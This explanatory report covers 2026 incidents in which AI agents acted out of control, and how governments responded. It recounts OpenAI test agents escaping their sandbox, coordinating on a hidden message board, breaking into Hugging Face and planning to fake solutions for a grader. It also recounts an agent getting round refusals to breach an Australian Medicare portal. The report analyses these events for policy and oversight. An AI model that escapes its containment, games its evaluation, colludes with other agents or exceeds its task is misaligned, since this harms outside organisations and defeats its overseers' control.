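# How governments respond when an AI system acts out of control

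## What is a rogue AI incident, and who in government deals with it?

A rogue AI incident is an event in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator had set. These systems are AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by using software tools to run commands, open web pages or move files with little human supervision. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's servers. US agencies did not publish a definition of a rogue AI incident until October.

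### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct route to the internet.

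OpenAI later invited in reviewers from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were explicitly told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail. But an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be beaten that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and from 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the public internet. There they collected login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

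OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion while it was happening, but OpenAI did not. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about odd behaviour inside OpenAI's network set off an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's responders found credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled in its clean-up. The two companies worked out from this that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face's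 announcement.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken over the package store with administrator rights. They took it offline, patched it and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating.

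The outside review's main finding is the scale of the communication between agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them ended up on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it. Their reasoning logs (the text a model generates before it acts) contain acknowledgements that the attack was outside the assigned task. They joined anyway, mostly because they reasoned that it would help the other agents' research into cheating.

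In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours. They assumed the scorer would also check *how* an agent had got its flag, so they spent days on ways to fake a legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just handed in the flags.

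The head-counts in this account are fairly solid, because they rest on a copy of the main message board and some 1,300 transcripts, which the reviewers think cover a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. The account of motives is less certain, because the reviewers had six days on the premises and far too much text to read. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of the events of 7 to 13 July only (the reviewers give 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all their material dates from 7 July on). The review therefore did not cover the takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July or the quality of the company's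 response.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The American definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers. The document is from three agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator used to define the task or secure human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit. An incident can happen while a company is training, testing or using an agent, and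 it need not affect anyone outside the company.

A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The full term in the document is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". US agencies now use this term where almost everyone else writes AI. It also appears in the names of the units involved, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies define an SI agent as any system that can receive information, interact with an environment and carry out actions on its own in service of a goal, which clearly covers the agents of July 2026. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far beyond human ability, but the agencies' definition includes no test of intelligence.

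The two definitions cover events in OpenAI's chronology from well before the attack. On 8 May an agent in a training run, stuck on a task that needed files it could not download, tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, which looks like a near-miss. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. On a plain reading this was a control incident, because the agents had got round a control that the operator had imposed, and it came more than six weeks before anyone at Hugging Face had cause to worry. The only way to read it otherwise is to argue that it was not "significant", a term the guidance does little to clarify. The agencies ask developers to set their own criteria for severity, and they list a scoring system among the things still to be worked out. For now, the decision about whether an event is significant may fall to whoever is on call. Even so, lawyers writing in the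 National Law Review expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

The agencies distinguished a control incident from the older category of cybersecurity incident, which US law defines by actual or imminent harm to information or an information system, or by a breach of security rules. A system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. The July events were a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI, but either kind can occur without the other. An ordinary ransomware attack doesn't involve an AI agent acting out of control. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves machinery it was not supposed to touch or writes to outsiders without permission has caused a control incident even if every computer involved is secure.

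This distinction matters because the source and the target usually belong to different organisations, and each has only part of the evidence. On 16 July Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions and knew that an autonomous AI agent had produced them, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know there was anything in them to look for. A reporting system built around targets would have collected Hugging Face's records and missed OpenAI's transcripts.

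### What counts as "uninstructed"

The most important word in the definition is "uninstructed." The agencies explain that an action is uninstructed when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Three cases show how this test applies.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits the definition because nobody directed OpenAI's agents to carry it out, and their instructions ruled out every method except one. One could argue that the agents were only doing as they were told, since OpenAI had told them to hack something and had removed the filters that might have held them back. But the definition depends on the action, not the goal, and the agents' goal is disputed. OpenAI's statement describes models fixed on the narrow testing goal it gave them. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, in a brief that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns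 Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, holds that they pursued a goal the developers "had not assigned", namely cheating and hiding the evidence. That disagreement matters a good deal for how to train AI systems, but an official can decide whether a control incident has occurred without resolving it.

The definition is harder to apply when agents act on requests and assignments from other agents, as many of the 700 did. They may have taken these for instructions, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. If another agent counts as an "adversarial source", then most of the participants were instructed, and only the agents that led them caused an incident. The agencies can't have meant this, but their definition does not exclude it. Human error also makes the definition hard to apply. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed four incidents between July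 and September in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during cyber tests. In one of them, the Hindustan Times reports, the model reached a real business with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The operator had asked for an attack, but only on the fictional target.

An attacker can also mislead an agent by planting text in a web page or email that the agent reads, which security engineers call prompt injection. The operator may be as surprised as OpenAI was, and the damage may be identical. Yet the agencies treat the resulting actions as *instructed*, because an adversary supplied the instruction, and so do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately built backdoor the same way. This is reasonable, because there is a culprit to find and the remedy is to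 keep hostile text away from the agent. The term "primary cause" still leaves room for mixed cases, such as an agent that starts by following a planted message and then does much more than the message asked.

An agent that a criminal directs is, in principle, the simplest of the three cases. If the criminal is also the agent's operator, the agent is working as its operator intends. This is crime committed with a new tool, and the police are responsible for dealing with it.

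The victim can't tell these cases apart at the time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), for example, says the company did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggests either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable one without any. Both possibilities assume a human attacker. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, which was right given the evidence it had, but that evidence pointed to the wrong case. The agents' instructions and reasoning logs would have settled the question, but they were on OpenAI's servers. Early on, only the developer, which has the most to lose from the answer, can establish that an incident was uninstructed.

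### What people mean by "loss of control"

Politicians and journalists seldom say "control incident". They say "loss of control", and they mean very different things by it.

A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. Under the definition in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own when they have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. The definition sets no minimum harm or duration, so an incident lasting one afternoon might qualify.

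Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive and uncontrolled behaviour in AI systems, had looked at the whole range of usage the year before. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that some definitions turn on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control; some take in failures that already happen, others only the doings of far more advanced machines. Instead of picking a winner, its researchers went through 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and sorted them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three bands came out:

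- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold at which the US government treats an event as national in scale.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The Hugging Face incident has a different label in each of these vocabularies. In Apollo's scheme, it would seem to be a deviation, based on the harm disclosed so far. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, citing the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The UN panel was more cautious than its definition required. Its main finding is that the *risk factors* came together: a misaligned goal (one at odds with what the developer intended), the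 capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it adds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that the next one will be stopped.

Incident counts are just as loosely defined. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, logged 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to the Hindustan Times. At that rate, most of them must be small deviations, and because the centre tracks reported incidents, some of the rise may reflect the attention that followed July. A minister who thinks 11 incidents a day means 11 events like the Hugging Face breach will overreact. Ministers may also get used to "loss of control" meaning something minor and respond slowly to a serious incident. Apollo gives these two dangers as its reason for separating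 the bands.

The heated debate about AI risk doesn't help. At the launch of the UN brief, AFP asked panel members about a former Anthropic employee's claim that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, replied that one must separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. The term "control incident" is useful because it relies only on what can be known, since it describes something that has already happened and can be checked against a log.

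### Who deals with it, and what each wants first

On paper an incident travels outward from the company that runs the agent to the people's representatives, and passes through six sets of hands.

The developer is supposed to know about an incident first, and its first priority is to stop the system. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled the 311 repositories that had served as message boards. By the end of the day, they had blocked the test from running. The developer's next priority is to manage what others learn. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers as well as security experts, and it kept the right to redact non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, though the reviewers say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without disclosure.

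The affected party wants to remove the intruder and then find out who it was. Hugging Face closed the hole, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. When it tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, their safety filters unexpectedly blocked the logs because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own hardware instead. In July the affected party was ahead of the developer at every step, which reversed the order set out on paper. If the affected party is a public body, the government is a victim of the incident before it acts as an authority.

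A national cyber agency such as CISA tries to protect other potential victims. It needs technical details quickly to find out who else the agents reached and which flaws other organisations must patch. Both questions arose in July. OpenAI eventually found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and the flaws the agents had found were in a commercial product. For a cyber agency's work, it makes little difference whether a person or a machine was responsible. The difference matters more to the newer AI units at NIST and the NSA, which ask developers in their guidance to explain the unsanctioned behaviour itself as well as the break-in.

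The July events offer less direct evidence about the remaining three, so this section infers their roles from their duties. A regulator will want to know whether the company broke a rule and whether the system should be allowed to keep running. A system can be stopped only if somebody is able to turn it off, which is why the Reserve Bank of India, in draft guidance published two weeks before the attack, proposed that banks be able to override, suspend or deactivate their models.

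A minister needs to know whether the incident is over in order to decide whether to use any powers the government has, and what to say in public before the facts are known. Confusion about what "loss of control" means also affects the minister most, because reporters will use the phrase and expect a yes or no answer.

The legislature usually gets involved last, and asks who knew what and when. In OpenAI's case, the obvious events to examine are the observation in May, the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The evidence is mostly in internal messages and post-incident reviews. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review about the new guidance advise companies to have counsel direct such reviews where appropriate, to preserve whatever legal protection from disclosure they can.

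## How did Australia handle the breach of its Medicare portal?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up figures on medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for data about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the federal agency responsible for Medicare, ran the portal. Australia's parliament has already asked who knew what about the breach and when. On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament, at the request of Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia.

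*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, is a chronology based on these papers. OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and the news then took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Its task involved searching the web, so unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face three weeks later, it did not have to escape from a sandbox first.

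The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, and failed. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, Canberra time (still 18 June in California). The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

According to an email that OpenAI eventually sent to Services Australia, which ABC News obtained, the model had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. This looks like remote code execution, which is among the worst flaws a server can have, because an intruder who can run commands can often do far more than read files. The model did fairly little with this access. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created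 a small test file and read it back. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept access to the server.

The portal held little that could have hurt anyone. *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα*, from the Greek news site Dnews, lists vaccination data, statistics on subsidised medicines, information about the organ donor register and annual reports, all in aggregate form. Stephen Duckett, a former head of the health department, told ABC that the figures come from individual events such as doctor visits, but that nobody can recover personal details from the totals. Some of the files were not public when the agent reached them. Marles, the deputy prime minister, said they were "not particularly sensitive" and that the government had since published the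 information.

Australia has had much worse data breaches than this one, in which OpenAI's agent is not known to have taken anyone's personal details. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists recent breaches for comparison. In 2022, criminals took personal and health-claims data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, the country's largest health insurer. In 2024, an attack on MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, exposed the health information of around 12.9 million people and helped put the company out of business.

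The delay did create a risk, though, and this seems a better reason for anger at OpenAI than anything the agent read. The government server stayed open to commands from strangers from 19 June until at least 14 September, when Services Australia was working on a fix. OpenAI knew about the hole for four weeks before it wrote to the agency, which was unaware of it. Someone with worse intentions could have found and used it in that time.

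### OpenAI's 83 days

OpenAI did not notice the June breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it began searching old evaluation and training runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare case. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August, probably because it was still that day in California.)

The size of that search partly explains why it took 54 days to find the breach. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. In early October, the company said the review was costing more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to process roughly 50 petabytes of data.

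That does not explain the 29 days between the internal record and the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. This reason has some merit, since a vague warning about a government website could have caused needless alarm. But the most useful fact for Services Australia was that its server ran commands from the public internet, and OpenAI's security team presumably knew that by the time it documented the case.

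OpenAI also had an easy opportunity to disclose the breach during those 29 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology leaders about collaborating on their most advanced models. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, has said that there was no notification before 10 September, so the breach apparently did not come up. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in and did not mention it, or had still not been told about it after about three weeks.

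OpenAI finally wrote to Services Australia at 2.42 am Canberra time on Thursday 10 September. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It used an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, such as bug reports from independent researchers.

Press reports usually give the delay as 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days using either country's dates for both events.

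### Fourteen days in Canberra

Services Australia's cybersecurity team opened the email during its "daily sweep" at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Gallagher later admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Even a daily check should have caught the message within 24 hours.

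After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the team began checking whether the flaw was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Staff had also started to repair and harden the system, and analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations centre worked on the case overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from specialists in penetration testing (breaking into one's own systems to find weaknesses). The same day, Services Australia reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency also responsible for national cyber security.

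This was a respectable response to a bug report, but OpenAI's email also admitted that a model had already used the flaw to read internal files and write to the server. Even so, the staff's first step was to establish that the flaw existed, and McDonald's heads-up on Monday was about a vulnerability. They appear to have handled the email according to the inbox it came through. OpenAI bears much of the blame for that, because it chose the inbox and led with the word "vulnerability". But if the staff had first asked who had been inside the server and what they had done there, they would have had grounds to call the ASD on Friday afternoon.

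The next step took about four days, which was slower still considering how few people it involved. The ASD already knew of the breach, but the Prime Minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after OpenAI's email, which would be about 19 September. The National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who pulls together the government's response to serious cyber incidents, learned at the same time. So did Australia's AI Safety Institute, which tests and analyses new AI models and was the part of government best placed to understand what an agent might have been doing on the server.

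| Stage | Canberra dates | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June – 12 August | 54 days | Nobody |
| Internal record to email | 12 August – 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 – 11 September | 35½ hours | OpenAI; the email sat unread |
| First reading to confirmation and notice to the ASD | 11 – 15 September | 4 days | Security and technology staff at Services Australia |
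| Notice to the ASD to notice to the Prime Minister's office | 15 – about 19 September | about 4 days | Services Australia and the ASD |
| Prime Minister's office to public announcement | about 19 – 24 September | about 5 days | The centre of government |

The whole sequence took 97 days, 83 of them before the email. Attributing all 83 to OpenAI is a little unfair, because neither side knew about the intrusion for the first 54. The portal was Services Australia's own server, and the agency's monitoring missed the intrusion just as OpenAI's did. Of the remaining 43 days, OpenAI kept the matter to itself for 29 and the government took the other 14, so the company was responsible for roughly two-thirds of the avoidable delay and the state for one-third.

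Officials spent some of the government's 14 days on work they had to do before speaking, including fixing the flaw and finding out what the agent had done. OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on Tuesday 22 September, twelve days after offering one, and Gallagher said the government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had been doing. The tabled papers also show delays by OpenAI in this period. The nine days officials took to pass the news up through the government are harder to excuse, because they didn't need a briefing to pass on an unconfirmed report.

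Services Australia had a record of responding slowly to incidents. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises an audit from before the breach, in which the national audit office (ANAO) rated the agency only "partly effective" at managing the privacy of client information. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time. Recorded privacy incidents had tripled in four years, to 11,413. These figures concern personal information, which the OpenAI agent does not seem to have touched, so they show a pattern of delay but don't prove that it explains how the agency handled this breach. Still, an agency with that caseload was likely to put an unusual email about a statistics portal in the queue.

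### Who would announce it first

The emails and texts show government staff worrying, reasonably, that OpenAI would make the breach public before the government was ready. On 16 September, the day after Services Australia confirmed the flaw, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of them about the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", but still intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The government, which had been slow to tell its own leaders about the breach, could therefore have learned from a company blog post that the news was public.

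The staff had two reasons to want control over the timing of OpenAI's announcement. An early announcement could have drawn attackers to a server that was still open. It would also have embarrassed ministers, who would have faced questions they could not answer. The security concern weakened as the repairs went on, but the political one lasted until the announcement.

Albanese made the announcement in New York on Thursday 24 September, Australian time, after a phone call with Altman. He said the agent had reached both public and non-public files, the ASD was helping with a forensic investigation, and there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, official transcript, 2026). He called OpenAI's delay "way too long" and its use of a public mailbox unacceptable. He also said Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols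 had fallen short.

The timing of the announcement suited the Prime Minister. He had flown to California on 18 September to meet technology leaders, about a day before his office heard of the breach. On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of the most advanced AI models. On the day of the announcement, he cited the breach in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly as a reason for common standards. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that journalists asked Jane Hume, the opposition's deputy leader, about the coincidence, and that she was reluctant to comment. An innocent explanation is also possible, since the technical briefing took place on the Tuesday and the announcement followed two days later. The known dates are consistent with both political timing and a prompt response to the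 briefing, and the political opportunity may simply have made it easier for the government to act promptly.

The government spoke quickly, which made its statements less accurate. Albanese told reporters he assumed the agent was looking into medicine spending for commercial reasons, although OpenAI had described the work as an internal evaluation. He also named three other sites that the company's agents might have interacted with, belonging to Victoria's health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles said these contacts appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

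That reassurance proved wrong within the week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed more than one Australian government website in ways they were not authorised to. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists the affected sites as Services Australia and the three others. In the Victorian case, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset's *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä*, an agent looking for figures on the use of skin products and medicines found the task difficult and took unauthorised steps to complete it. By 6 October, at least five federal and state websites were confirmed to have been affected, and some had yielded non-public data. Marles had described what the government knew on 24 September, much of which came from OpenAI.

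### The task force and the question of a crime

From the start, ministers said the breach had done little harm but treated it as serious. Marles told the public that the impact was "relatively minor", but he also called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable" and a warning about technology built without safeguards. The data was trivial, but an agent working on an ordinary research question had treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around, and the next portal might hold more important data. Public opinion also gave ministers reason to take the breach seriously. Australians treasure Medicare, and in a JWS Research survey in August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the breach, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

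The government set up a task force under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to carry out an "urgent and immediate review". Its members include the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Office of AI, which the government created in July to oversee the design of national AI standards. The task force will decide whether existing procedures suit cyber incidents involving AI, and its findings will feed into legislation on AI standards. Several of its members heard about the breach late and can draw on that experience, but Services Australia is also helping to review its own performance.

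A separate forensic investigation, with help from the ASD, is meant to establish what the agent did and whether it affected other government systems. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's defences had missed it. Under Gallagher, officials have already closed the portal, an old system separate from the rest of Medicare, and moved its data to more secure systems. In October the government was also reviewing its IT and cyber security more broadly. On 1 December, Information Age listed the task force and a "rapid review" by government agencies among the results of the breach. Neither appears to have published findings by then.

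OpenAI has promised its own task force, separate from the official one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that it will include independent Australian experts and recommend ways to manage the risks of more capable agents, with a focus on how companies notify and coordinate with governments. The company also offered credits and technical help to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. OpenAI has useful experience to contribute from its own failure to notify the government properly, but it also has an interest in how strict the recommendations are.

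It is still unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Albanese said on the first day that the inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) lists the question among the task force's jobs. The government was still considering it on 6 October. Information Age's December account mentions no charge in its summary of the consequences.

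Prosecution would be difficult because computer-crime offences generally depend on what a person intended and knew, and no person seems to have intended this intrusion. A prosecutor would instead have to find fault in the company's decisions, such as giving a model without its usual safeguards access to live websites. Prosecuting OpenAI on the basis of its own report would also give other developers a reason to stay silent, unless the law required them to disclose breaches. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered this breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

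### The October hearing and the 2027 law

Parliament's joint select committee on AI had asked for Altman, but OpenAI sent Kwon, who appeared in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) notes that Kwon was senior enough to show the company was serious, but that Altman would have drawn far more coverage. Outside the hearing, Kwon read a statement to the press and took no questions.

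Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the Services Australia incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon did not defend OpenAI's response. He said the company should have told those affected much sooner and had learned to share even partial information. In future, he said, it would use the right channels so that several parts of a government would hear at once. He told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly, is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, and will monitor the training of new models more closely. It had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Information Age reports that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

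Kwon also described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. The advice is sound, though strange coming from OpenAI, whose agent had broken in. His description also weakens the possible defence that nobody could have foreseen the breach because it took rare skill. If the attack was simple, OpenAI had reason to expect that a persistent model on the open web would try something like it.

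Anthropic gave evidence the same day. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, and would report any such case to the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". That promise matters because Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, but no Australian case has tested it.

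Both companies said they would welcome a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which the government was then considering. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut about 26 days from the 97 in the Medicare case. Only a duty to monitor agents while they run could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked through its logs. A reporting rule would have sped up the government's own handling only if the law also named someone to read the notice on arrival and pass it on. Such a rule would place a fairly small burden on companies. Australia currently has no federal oversight of AI models, according to Rebecca Johnson, a University of Sydney specialist in evaluating AI. She told The Straits Times that developers should also have to report regularly on their evaluations, including the methods that agents use to reach their answers. Methods matter because a test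 that scores only the answer would give full marks to an agent that broke into the portal to find it.

More broadly, the Labor government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. This work predates the breach, as the Office of AI was already designing national standards, which the government expects to cover both AI companies and data centre operators. The breach has made the political case easier to make. As of 1 December, the law was still only planned, and the government had announced no further progress on the reporting duty since saying in October that it was "considering" it.

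The government also wants investment from the AI companies it plans to regulate, and influence over them. Albanese has been trying to attract AI investment, and Marles's September trip to California was about collaboration. Australia's main cyber security departments and agencies have urged the government to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models in the country, so that the state gains "access and influence" over them. The companies say this would require changes to copyright law, which Australian rights holders oppose. Ministers are considering whether to let the companies train on copyrighted Australian material. Strict AI regulation could put some of the investment at risk, but a country that hosts the training would have more direct ways to find out what an agent had done than a notice in a public inbox.

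## How did Washington respond to the incidents of 2026?

Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress were still sending the company letters. In Australia, an OpenAI executive answered a parliamentary committee's questions in person twelve days after the prime minister announced the Medicare breach. By mid-November 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump had set up a task force and got six companies to sign a one-page list of promises. The FTC's demands appear to be the only US measure that a developer could not lawfully ignore.

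### Letters from Congress

Congress was already looking for a general approach to AI before the July attack. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in early June when the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, two representatives from opposite parties had a draft "Great American AI Act", and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. OpenAI's framework would write recent and pending state laws into national law.

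The first letter about the attack itself came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also noted that safety filters can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face had found.

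Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led a more demanding letter on 10 August. He and his colleagues asked for the agents' logs by 24 August and argued that Congress must hold hearings, conduct a full investigation and pass federal guardrails (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI provided some of what they had asked for on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

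OpenAI's reply is the best evidence of how much information a member of Congress can get by letter. Casar (2026) called it insufficient. OpenAI had pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post, the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from other companies, but had not released the logs. Among other things, Casar still did not know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, or what had happened to the stolen credentials. He had also asked whether OpenAI had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. OpenAI named none in its reply, so six weeks after the attack became public, he still could not find out from the company whether it had. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

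Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more power behind his request because he belonged to the majority and chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. His letter of 9 September, first reported in *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026), gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over a wide range of documents.

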